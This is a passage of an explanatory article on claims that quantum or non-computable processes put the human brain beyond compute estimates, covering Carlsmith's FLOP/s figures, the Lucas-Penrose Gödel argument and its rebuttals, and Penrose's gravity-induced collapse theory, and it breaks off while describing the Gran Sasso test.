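# Claims that quantum or non-computable processes put the brain beyond compute estimates

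## What brain compute estimates assume and what would break them

A brain compute estimate is an estimate of how much computing power would be enough to match what the human brain can do. Researchers usually state it in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition, a multiplication or a similar arithmetic step on two numbers. AI forecasters use these estimates to judge when computers will have the raw capacity for human-level work.

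These figures share the premise that an ordinary computer with finite resources can do what the brain does. A few physicists, physicians and philosophers disagree. Some think that quantum effects inside neurons contribute to thought, and some think that thought includes steps no algorithm can reproduce. People often discuss these proposals as a single idea, but if true, they would affect an estimate in very different ways.

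### The arithmetic

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, produced figures that later writers still rely on. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. The method he trusts most starts from how neurons signal. A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels down a long fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it affects other neurons. Each arrival of a spike at a synapse counts as one event, and the estimate gives each event a price in arithmetic:

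FLOP/s ≈ number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse

Carlsmith multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. The simplest model, in which each arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, needs one FLOP per arrival. He allows up to 100 for more complicated synapses and for learning, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A model must also work out when each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of roughly 10^11 neurons, this also takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

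The inputs have changed little since. *More than MACs (2025)*, a paper on brain-inspired hardware, uses 0.7 spikes per second and the same range of synapse counts. Multiplying these gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 events per second, or at most a little under 10^15 FLOP/s if each event counts as one operation.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a plausible range for matching the brain's abilities. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These probabilities are his personal degrees of confidence about unsettled science. His estimates are of how much compute would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to write. They don't establish the minimum, and a more efficient program might need far less.

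Carlsmith's ceiling of 10^21 FLOP per second rests partly on physics. Erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules or so at body temperature, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If one FLOP is enough to imitate what the brain does with each erasure, then matching the brain takes at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, because a computation can in principle avoid erasing bits. He gives more weight to how inefficient neurons are. A single spike in the cortex dissipates around ten billion times the Landauer limit or more, so it seems unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the physical limit.

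Other estimates vary more than this range suggests. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain (2025)* estimates roughly 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. One of its two calculations uses the fastest rate at which a neuron could fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, where Carlsmith uses the average rate, and that choice alone accounts for a factor of a thousand or more. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale (2026)* gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17 and adopts 10^16 as a convenient unit, while *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds (2026)* uses Carlsmith's 10^15. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the hardware requirements for emulating a brain "radically uncertain" and repeat a range of 10^15 to 10^30 from a 2008 roadmap. Emulation is a stricter goal, since it means reproducing the brain's internal workings as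 well as its abilities, but the spread of fifteen orders of magnitude still shows how much the estimates depend on the level of detail required.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Carlsmith assumes, without defending it, that sufficiently powerful computers can perform any cognitive task that the human brain can. He notes that most scientists share this assumption and that those who dispute it include the philosophers John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. He also considers only non-quantum computers, leaving quantum proposals to an endnote.

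The calculation itself depends more on another assumption. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes (2020)*, his summary of the project, Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can therefore ignore or summarise the chemistry behind them. This is a strong argument against simulating every molecule, but it does not show that the chemistry is always easy to summarise. If a neuron internally performed a very long calculation before each spike, a model that predicted the spikes might have to perform one just as long.

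The estimate does not assume that the brain works like a digital computer, or that neurons do anything resembling floating point arithmetic. If the brain is analogue, noisy or massively parallel, the compute needed per event may change, but the method still applies. The estimate concerns the ability to perform tasks, not consciousness. Carlsmith defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and producing code that solves it. His numbers would not change if computers could do everything people do, but without any inner experience. Penrose's theory threatens them because he makes the stronger claim that a purely computational machine could not even behave convincingly as though it were conscious.

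### Some terms from computing and physics

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a device that follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. It can run any algorithm, given enough time. A problem is computable if some Turing machine can solve every instance of it, and non-computable otherwise. The classic example of a non-computable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single algorithm can do this for all programs.

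A problem is non-computable if no algorithm can solve every instance of it, however fast the hardware. One example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. A problem that would take every computer on Earth a trillion years is still computable, and a fast enough machine could solve it quickly. Only a problem with infinitely many instances can be non-computable. For any finite list of programs, a table of correct answers exists and a computer could store it, but no general procedure can produce such a table for every list.

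A superposition is a quantum state that combines several alternatives at once, such as two positions of the same particle. A qubit is the unit of quantum information, a system with two basic states that, unlike an ordinary bit, can be in a superposition of both. Decoherence is the loss of usable superposition as a system interacts with its surroundings, and the decoherence time is how long a given superposition survives. Builders of quantum computers therefore spend much of their effort on shielding qubits. The physicist Matthew Fisher writes in *Are we quantum computers, or merely clever robots?* (2017), "Quantum computation requires isolation." Because the brain is warm and wet, any qubits in it would probably be hard to isolate.

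Microtubules are hollow tubes made of tubulin, a two-part protein, and form part of the internal skeleton of neurons and most other cells. They support the cell's structure and serve as tracks along which it moves cargo. In several of the proposals, they also process information.

### Three claims that people run together

**The brain has many more computing elements than neurons and synapses.** On this view, each neuron contains a vast number of protein molecules, and if these act as switches, the brain performs far more operations per second than the standard formula gives. Stuart Hameroff, an American anaesthesiologist, holds this view of the protein tubulin and has published operation counts based on it. Carlsmith lists a 2006 estimate by the physicist Jack Tuszynski of 10^21 FLOP/s from microtubules, and a 2002 estimate by the philosopher Paul Thagard of 10^21 calculations per second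 from proteins in general.

This claim doesn't require quantum mechanics. The switches could be classical, meaning that each is in one definite state at a time, and an ordinary computer could simulate them one by one. If the claim is right, the estimate is too low, but the compute required is still finite. Tuszynski's figure is a million times Carlsmith's central one, and Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that the brain requires more than that. In the 2008 roadmap, the estimate for simulating the random behaviour of individual molecules in the brain is 10^43 FLOP/s. That is infeasible in practice, but it doesn't challenge the premise that a computer could do it in principle.

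Counting smaller parts is also a poor way to estimate useful computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors running at a billion cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual performance of about 10^14 FLOP/s, because each useful operation takes many transistors. Adding tubulin to the formula therefore requires evidence that its changes of state perform computation that the spike count misses.

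A quantum computer can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Simulating one is hard because a full description of *n* qubits generally requires 2^*n* numbers, which is about 10^15 for 50 qubits and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. If thought depended on large quantum superpositions, an ordinary computer might need exponentially more steps than the brain takes, and counting spikes would not reveal this. The energy argument would also weaken, because the basic operations on qubits erase no information and the Landauer limit therefore sets no minimum energy for them.

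The number of steps would still be finite. Given enough time, a Turing machine can simulate any quantum computer to any desired accuracy, so quantum computation makes some problems faster to solve but doesn't make any non-computable problem computable. A quantum computer of the right design might also perform the brain's computation with modest resources, in which case FLOP/s would merely be the wrong unit. Fisher, the most careful advocate of quantum processing in the brain, proposes that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms serve as its qubits. He treats this as a working assumption to test by asking what biology would have to contain for it to be true, then looking for it.

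For quantum processes to put the brain beyond compute estimates, the brain would have to hold superpositions long enough to compute with them, and the outcome would have to affect which neurons fire. The presence of quantum mechanics in the brain is not enough, because it operates in every chemical bond.

**The brain does something non-computable.** Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic shows the mind to be more than a machine. Penrose has developed the argument since 1989, adding that the non-computable ingredient must come from physics we do not yet understand. If they are right, there is no correct figure to put in the formula, because no computer could match the brain, whether it ran at 10^21 or 10^43 FLOP/s, and neither could a quantum computer of any size. This is the only one of the three claims that makes the required compute unbounded.

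Penrose accepts that a computer could do a lot of what the brain does, and claims only that conscious understanding is non-computable. Even if he is right, compute estimates could remain sound for tasks that don't require such understanding. His argument does not settle how many tasks that leaves, and machines that write software and prove theorems make it harder to tell which tasks require conscious understanding.

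The claims are easy to confuse because Penrose and Hameroff combined them in the 1990s in a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In this theory, tubulin acts as a switch and enters superpositions, which collapse in a way that no algorithm can reproduce. People therefore tend to treat evidence for one part of the theory as evidence for the whole. An experiment that found a quantum effect in microtubules would not show that the brain computes with it, let alone that the result is non-computable. Likewise, a very short decoherence time would rule out quantum computation in microtubules but would not affect the classical count of tubulin switches. Lucas's argument includes no physical mechanism, so it has to be judged as logic, and no measurement on a neuron could refute it.

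## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not computers

The best-known argument that no computer can match the human mind rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It shows that any fixed set of rules for proving statements about numbers cannot prove some true ones. Lucas and Penrose hold that human mathematicians can recognise the truths the rules cannot prove, and conclude that mathematical thought does not follow such rules. If they are right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human, even in principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. Most logicians who have studied the argument reject it. Gödel believed its conclusion but did not think his theorem proved it.

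### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of starting assumptions, or axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Both must be definite enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

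Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number. The claim that a certain formula has no proof then becomes a claim about numbers, which the system can express. He used these codes to construct a formula, known as the system's Gödel sentence, that amounts to "this formula has no proof in this system". If the system proved this sentence, the sentence would be false, and the system could also verify that the proof exists and so contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its Gödel sentence, and since the sentence means that it has no proof, it is true. This is the first incompleteness theorem, and it holds for every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, however many axioms it has.

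His second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The system can prove that if it is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove the Gödel sentence, which the first theorem rules out.

These results apply to computers because formal systems and programs correspond. For every formal system there is a program that lists all its theorems, and for every program that outputs arithmetical statements there is a formal system that proves those statements and whatever follows from them.

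### The argument step by step

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, was the first to set the argument out at length with replies to objections. Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and refined it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Apart from differences in wording, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a computer can establish exactly the arithmetical truths that humans can. Call the corresponding formal system F.
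2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, G(F).
3. We can see that F is sound, and therefore consistent.
4. So we can see that G(F) is true.
5. We can therefore establish a truth that F cannot, which means that F did not capture our abilities after all.
6. The same reasoning works for any F, so no computer captures them.

Lucas points out that adding G(F) to the machine as a new axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because that instruction is itself a finite rule and the resulting system also has a Gödel sentence. Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a human can beat only one machine at a time, never all of them. Lucas answers that he is trying to show that minds differ from machines, not that they are better. He says that anyone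 who thinks the mind is a machine must name one machine that does everything a mind does, and that each candidate will fail on at least one sentence.

Lucas is right about both points, and the logic of the other steps is sound if we grant step 3. Nearly all the serious objections concern that step.

### The same point with programs

Lucas could have used Turing's theorem on the halting problem instead of Gödel's. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a look back at his original paper, admits that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines, but says that Gödel's gave him something more. Penrose often argues in Turing's terms, using "P-sentence" to mean any statement that a particular computation never halts. For instance, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it found one. The claim that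 this program runs forever is a P-sentence, and it is equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproved.

Every program can be assigned a number, and each can take a number as input. Suppose a program, Tester, contains every method mathematicians have for proving that programs run forever. Given a program and an input, Tester halts if it proves that the program never halts on that input. Otherwise it keeps running. A second program, Mirror, takes a number *n*, runs Tester on program *n* with input *n*, and halts if Tester halts. Mirror is a program, so it also has a number, say 47.

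When Mirror runs on input 47, Tester searches for a proof that program 47, which is Mirror, runs forever on input 47. If Tester found one and halted, Mirror would halt too, so the proof would be wrong. If Tester never makes mistakes, it must therefore run forever, and so must Mirror. We have shown that Mirror runs forever on input 47, but Tester can never establish this.

But this follows only if Tester makes no mistakes. If Tester has a bug that affects this case, Mirror halts and our conclusion is false. A computer could also follow the same reasoning and reach the same conditional conclusion. The philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, uses this to argue that if human reasoning were some sound system F, we could prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but we could not prove that F is consistent. Nothing in our experience of mathematics conflicts with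 that.

The logician Martin Davis argued in 1990 that a simple algorithm can write out the Gödel sentence of any formal system, so if humans have a special insight, it must lie in recognising which systems are consistent. Humans sometimes get this wrong. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege built a system meant to provide a foundation for arithmetic, and it turned out to be inconsistent.

### Humans make mistakes

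The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans might be inconsistent machines. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, and step 2 does not apply to it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, likewise saw no reason to assume that people or machines must be perfectly consistent. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing also regarded giving up consistency as the obvious way around Gödel's result.

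Lucas replies that our contradictions are mistakes, more like a machine's occasional malfunctions than its normal operation. When people notice that they have contradicted themselves, they withdraw something, whereas a truly inconsistent system would assert anything. He also considers a machine that hides its inconsistency with a rule, such as rejecting the longer of any two conflicting proofs, but dismisses it as too arbitrary to model rational thought.

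People correct contradictions when they notice them, so they do not behave like the inconsistent systems of logic textbooks. But this does not show that their beliefs are consistent, or that they could know it if they were. Software can also contain errors and correct them. To infer that the software's Gödel sentence is true, someone would have to know that the corrections had removed every contradiction. Lucas thinks that we are entitled to assert our own consistency because thought would be impossible if we did not assume it, and because Gödel only ruled out a formal proof from inside the system. But having to assume consistency is different from knowing it, and a machine could work on the same assumption.

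Replying to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) accepts that individual mathematicians often make mistakes, but says that his argument concerns what mathematical understanding could establish in principle. He adds that errors can be corrected and that mathematicians can usually recognise them given enough time. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would fail too.

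This idealisation weakens the argument against brain compute estimates, which try to match real brains, with their errors and limited lifespans. Penrose grants that it may seem "not unreasonable" for real mathematicians to be entirely computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he can't see how a computational being could come close to a non-computational standard. A program can do so by proving that more and more other programs run forever, and correcting its errors along the way, without ever covering every case.

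### A system too complicated to check

Even if human mathematical reasoning is completely sound, step 3 also requires us to recognise that F is sound when we see it, and F might be as complicated as the brain.

Peter Koellner, a philosopher of mathematics at Harvard, illustrates the difficulty with a much simpler system. His paper *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When he wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent. To judge the consistency of every system, a person would have to settle every P-sentence, which no algorithm can do. Lucas and Penrose cannot assume that humans have this ability, because it is the non-computable power they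 are trying to prove we have.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel allowed that some finite set of rules might produce everything humans can prove, but said that we could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rules produce is true. He concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve, or both. His examples of such problems involved equations in whole numbers.

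The proof of this either-or claim, known as Gödel's disjunction, is short. Suppose that the human mind, idealised so that it proves only truths, is equivalent to a machine. The machine is then sound, so by the incompleteness theorem it can neither prove nor disprove some true statement. Humans can't settle that statement either, since they can prove only what the machine can. Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses machines and that no such unsolvable problem exists, but he claimed to have proved only the disjunction. *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions* (2020) disputes even that, arguing that a claim about human minds must rest partly on non-mathematical assumptions. The idealisation is one such assumption, so the objection is fair, but it weakens Lucas's and Penrose's arguments at least as much.

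Lucas answers by putting the burden on his opponent. In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, he says that he will take a proposed model of the mind seriously only if its proposer vouches for its consistency. Once the proposer does so, Lucas can conclude that the model's Gödel sentence is true. But a model could be correct even if nobody can vouch for its consistency. The contest is also unfair, because Lucas receives information that the machine does not. If someone gave the machine the same assurance as a new axiom, it could derive the Gödel sentence too. Lucas would say that it had become a different machine, but by the same standard he became a different reasoner when he accepted the assurance. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis granted that no machine could produce the full body of arithmetic that Lucas's reasoning licenses, but he saw no evidence that Lucas could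 reliably tell which sentences belong to it.

One of Penrose's answers, in *Shadows of the Mind*, is that we could check F because it would consist of axioms and rules, and mathematicians do not rely on rules they find dubious. Chalmers objects that F could be a simulation of an entire brain. A formal system equivalent to the simulation exists, but its "rules" might be as complicated as the simulation itself, and no one could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid.

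Penrose also finds it implausible that natural selection would produce an algorithm able to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, since such mathematics didn't matter to our ancestors. He thinks evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding. But a general capacity to learn and reason could be computational and would have been just as useful.

His last answer is that although the finished algorithm might be unfathomable, people could know the processes that built it, such as training a neural network. He argues that they could use this knowledge to construct the formal system that describes what a mathematical robot can establish. But people can know exactly how a program was produced without knowing that all its output is true. For example, the engineers who train large language models know the training procedure in detail but cannot guarantee that the models'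 answers are correct.

Logicians have also shown that no version of the first argument can succeed on the same assumptions. Koellner describes a formal theory, based on work by William Reinhardt in the 1980s, that has terms for what a machine can prove, what an ideal human can prove, and what is true. Its assumptions favor Lucas and Penrose, since the ideal human knows every truth of pure logic, follows every inference, proves nothing false, and knows what she can prove. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of this theory. Reinhardt proved that the theory is nevertheless consistent with the claim that the ideal human is a Turing machine. Timothy Carlson later proved that it remains consistent even if she knows that she is one, though she cannot know which one.

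Lucas and Penrose have shown at most that a person could not know that she is any particular machine. They conclude that she is not a machine, but she could be one without knowing which, just as someone can know that one of the tickets in a raffle has won without knowing which one. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this possibility in 1967.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose has another argument, which appears late in his long discussion of these questions in *Shadows of the Mind* and which most of his early critics missed. It is designed to work even if we can't tell whether F is sound by examining it. Penrose restates it using "I am F" as shorthand for the claim that F contains every method of mathematical proof open to humans:

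1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Human methods of proof are sound. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, the system that results from adding the statement "I am F" to F.
3. If I am F, then, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I have just reached it by reasoning from the supposition that I am F, which is precisely the reasoning F′ is meant to contain.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same holds for any other formal system.

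Here the soundness of F follows from the supposition, so we don't have to inspect a vast program to establish it. Chalmers thinks the argument avoids the obvious flaws of its predecessors, but he finds a problem in step 2, which requires us to be certain that our own reasoning is sound. He shows that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are computers.

Chalmers's proof uses a sentence, G, that amounts to "I do not believe G". Imagine a reasoner who knows basic arithmetic, draws simple inferences, is aware of what she believes and is certain that her beliefs are consistent. She can work out that if she believed G, she would believe both that she believes it and that she does not. Since she is certain that she has no such contradictory beliefs, she concludes that she does not believe G. But that conclusion is G itself, so she now believes G, and her beliefs are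 inconsistent. The proof does not assume that she is a machine. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blames the wrong premise, because we may well be sound but cannot be certain of it.

Penrose replies that a reasoner can trust herself without contradiction if she restricts what she asserts. He imagines a reasoner who asserts all the true P-sentences and nothing else. She can privately recognise that she is always right, because the sentence that led to the contradiction is not a P-sentence and she never has to assert it. He compares this to set theory, where mathematicians avoid paradox by not reasoning about the set of all sets.

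The example shows that trust in oneself is not always contradictory, but not that the six steps work under the restriction. Those steps involve statements about what the reasoner herself can prove, and some of these statements refer to the reasoning itself. Using the notion of truth without restriction in such cases leads to the paradox of "this sentence is false". Shapiro found in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that without restrictions the premises appear to be inconsistent, and that the usual restrictions either break the argument or require further assumptions. In 1998 Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford similarly objected that Penrose's conclusions depend on shifts between precise and loose senses of his key terms.

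Later attempts to rescue the argument used theories of truth that allow this kind of self-reference. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) found the argument invalid in one such theory. He proved that the theory can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's disjunction, even under stronger assumptions about human proof. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly. It offers a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but describes the result as implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of the theory.

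Koellner's results don't help those who want to prove that the mind is a computer either. Within his framework, both positions remain possible.

### What remains of the argument

Raatikainen, a philosopher of logic, names Gödel, Turing, Putnam, Davis, George Boolos, Solomon Feferman and Stewart Shapiro among those who found such arguments flawed. More recently, Wrigley, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, argues for a general audience that the theorems do not show the mind to be non-computational. In *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 talk that the Foundational Questions Institute posted in November 2026, Penrose still holds that consciousness goes beyond computable physics, and he looks for the non-computable element in the collapse of quantum states.

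In a newer objection, the logician Artemov (2026) argues that a formal system can prove its own consistency, and that this dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument. His paper, *Provability of Consistency*, describes a procedure that takes any proof in Peano arithmetic and constructs a second proof, also in Peano arithmetic, that the first does not end in a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can prove that this procedure always works. So there is one reasonable sense in which a machine can prove its own consistency, but Gödel's theorem still holds. Peano arithmetic still cannot prove the single formula that normally expresses its consistency, or its Gödel sentence, so Lucas could restate his argument using either. The older objection, that we may not be able to see whether F is consistent, is stronger.

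Gödel's theorem implies that any program that outputs only true statements of arithmetic will miss some true ones, however much computing power it has. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) studies what such limits mean for AI, but explicitly does not try to separate human reasoning from that of AI systems. If human reasoning is computable and sound, the same limit applies to us, and neither Lucas nor Penrose has shown that we escape it.

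Penrose also drew conclusions about behaviour that people can now compare with real machines. *Shadows of the Mind* includes an imaginary conversation with a robot mathematician, and in his 1996 reply he said he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could converse so fluently and intelligently, but language models now do. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) observes that AI systems outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, and that nobody had to build in any special capacity for self-reference. He leaves open whether Penrose could be right about consciousness. The fluency of language models counts against Penrose's view that whatever computers lack would show up in ordinary conversation, but it does not refute the logical argument, since Lucas always accepted that machines might outdo humans in almost every respect.

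The philosopher Tim Maudlin questioned whether the argument could have any observable consequences. Everything a person says or writes in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce the same output. Penrose answers that a table of stored responses would have to be exponentially larger than anything in the person's head, and that whoever filled it in would need understanding to get the answers right. This is a good reply to the giant table. But a much smaller program could reason from axioms stronger than any that mathematicians normally use, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent it from proving everything that human mathematicians will ever prove. The Gödel sentence it could not prove would encode the whole program. For a program as complicated as a brain, no mathematician could write that sentence down, let alone see that it is true.

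## Gravity-induced collapse as a source of non-computable events

If mathematical understanding is non-computable, as Penrose concludes from Gödel's theorem, then something in the brain must behave in a way that no algorithm can reproduce. Known physics has no candidate for this. The Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum state changes between measurements, is deterministic and computable. Measurement results are random, but randomness doesn't meet Penrose's requirement either, because a mathematician who sees that a statement is true is not guessing, and a computer can also use a random number generator.

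Penrose therefore looks for new physics where he thinks existing theory is incomplete. In their review of their theory, *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) describe the incompleteness of quantum theory as "the only serious possibility". The incompleteness they mean is the measurement problem. According to the Schrödinger equation, a device that measures a superposed particle should end up in a superposition of different readings, yet people only ever see one. Textbooks add a separate rule that measurement makes the state jump, or collapse, to one of the alternatives. The rule does not explain why measuring devices are special when they are made of the same particles as everything else.

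Penrose thinks that collapse is a physical process that gravity causes, whether or not anyone is looking. He calls this objective reduction. Some physicists instead treat collapse as a change in the observer's knowledge, and others think that every alternative occurs in its own branch of the universe.

### From two places to two spacetimes

Suppose a speck of matter is in a superposition of two positions. In general relativity, mass curves spacetime, so each position gives spacetime a slightly different geometry, and the speck's superposition is also a superposition of two spacetimes. Quantum theory needs a definite notion of time to describe how a state changes, but the two geometries do not share one. Penrose infers that the superposition has an uncertain energy and cannot last. In *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, Penrose (2026) compares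 it to an unstable atomic nucleus, which decays sooner the more uncertain its energy is.

The size of this uncertainty is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions, E_G. For a rigid object, imagine two identical copies in exactly the same place, then pull one of them away to the second position. E_G is the energy this takes if gravity is the only force between them. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write it as

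E_G = (G/2) ∬ δρ(**r**) δρ(**r′**) / |**r** − **r′**| d³**r** d³**r′**

Here G is Newton's gravitational constant and δρ is the density at a point in one alternative minus the density there in the other. Penrose's own convention differs by a constant factor. The superposition then lasts for about

τ = ħ / E_G

where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Heavier objects and wider separations collapse faster. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that an isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, whereas a 10-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than 10^-43 seconds. The formula gives only an average, like a half-life, and the exact moment of each collapse is random. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had already reached the same formula by another route, so physicists call it the Diósi-Penrose model.

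Orch OR applies gravity-induced collapse to the brain. It proposes that tubulins in many neurons enter a joint superposition, which grows until it reaches the threshold for collapse. In the theory, the collapse is a moment of consciousness, and it selects tubulin states that influence which neurons fire. On conventional estimates, decoherence would destroy the superposition long before it reached the threshold.

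### How much of the brain must take part

Hameroff and Penrose often use a τ of 25 milliseconds, the interval between cycles of the 40-hertz brain waves that they associate with consciousness. This requires an E_G of 1.05 × 10^-34 / 0.025, or about 4 × 10^-33 joules, roughly 700 billion times smaller than the Landauer limit. They do not consider this a problem, because E_G is an uncertainty in energy and does not have to power anything.

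Most of a protein's mass is in its atomic nuclei, so Hameroff and Penrose calculate E_G from carbon nuclei that shift by about their own size. Each nucleus contributes G*m*²/*a*, or about 10^-47 joules, where *m* is its mass and *a* is its radius, which they take to be 2.5 × 10^-15 metres. The collapse therefore needs around 4 × 10^14 nuclei. A tubulin has about the mass of 9,000 carbon nuclei, so this would require about 4 × 10^10 tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose give 2 × 10^10 and describe their numbers as extremely rough. A neuron contains about 10^9 tubulins, so if 0.1% of them take part, a superposition of 2 × 10^10 tubulins extends over 20,000 neurons.

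They also suggest a newer version in which collapse takes only 10^-8 seconds and the slower brain waves arise as beats between faster vibrations. A shorter superposition is easier to protect but needs more mass. They estimate that this superposition would involve a billion neurons, or 1% of the brain. But 10^-8 seconds is 2.5 million times shorter than 25 milliseconds, so the same arithmetic with 0.1% of tubulins taking part gives 50 billion neurons, more than half the brain.

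### A theory of when, but not of which

Objective reduction, as Penrose uses the term, means that collapse is a real event, that gravity causes it, and that its outcome is non-computable. Collapse could be real without involving gravity. In the 1980s the physicists Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a model in which particles collapse at random, at a rate set by new constants of nature. Gravity could also cause collapse without making it non-computable. In Diósi's version the outcomes are random, so a computer with a random number generator could simulate them. Penrose's argument from Gödel requires the outcomes to be non-computable.

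No equations support the claim that the outcome of collapse is non-computable. The formula for τ predicts roughly when a superposition will collapse, but not which alternative will survive. Hameroff and Penrose write that collapse could select states "in accordance with some non-computational new physics", but they do not propose a law of selection or say which non-computable problem it would solve. They describe everything before the collapse as deterministic and algorithmic, and the timing as random, so the non-computability must lie entirely in the choice of outcome. Hameroff's *Consciousness, the brain, and space-time geometry* likewise says only that he and Penrose "contend" that self-collapse "introduces non-computability".

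Penrose argues by elimination that collapse is non-computable. He holds that the mind does something non-computable, that the rest of physics is computable or random, and that physics is incomplete in its account of collapse, so the non-computable ingredient must be there. His claim about physics therefore depends on the Gödel argument and can't also serve as evidence for it. *Shadows of the Mind* also describes a toy universe whose next state depends on whether a given set of tiles can cover an infinite plane, a question that no algorithm can answer in every case. The example shows that a deterministic law can be non-computable, but it has no connection to gravity or collapse.

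In *Can computers become conscious?* (2016), a reply to Penrose at a symposium, Aaronson credits him as almost the only AI sceptic to name a physical property that would set brains apart from computers. But Aaronson sees no compelling reason to think any physical process can solve uncomputable problems. He adds that a device that solved the halting problem would seem just as robotic as a Turing machine, so it is unclear how that ability would explain consciousness.

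Experiments could hardly show whether collapse is non-computable without a law to test. Hameroff and Penrose accept that in most situations a superposition becomes entangled with its surroundings, whose randomness would completely mask any non-computable influence on the outcome. Collapse would then look exactly as standard quantum mechanics predicts. Even in a well-isolated system, a finite record of outcomes could show that they were not random, but not that they were non-computable, because some algorithm can reproduce any finite record.

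### The search at Gran Sasso

Whether gravity causes collapse is easier to test. The direct test is to put something heavy into a superposition and see whether it collapses in the predicted time. Penrose and colleagues proposed this in 2003 with a tiny mirror of about 10^-12 kilograms, which should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. Isolating such an object for long enough is very difficult. Physicists have put some 10^16 carbon atoms in diamond into a shared superposition, but it lasted only about 10^-12 seconds.

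Diósi's version allows an indirect test because he supplied equations for how collapse unfolds. In his model, random noise constantly acts on all matter, so particles jitter slightly even if nobody has prepared a superposition. Charged particles that jitter emit radiation. An experimenter can therefore look for this radiation by counting photons from an ordinary lump of matter in a place with very little background radiation.

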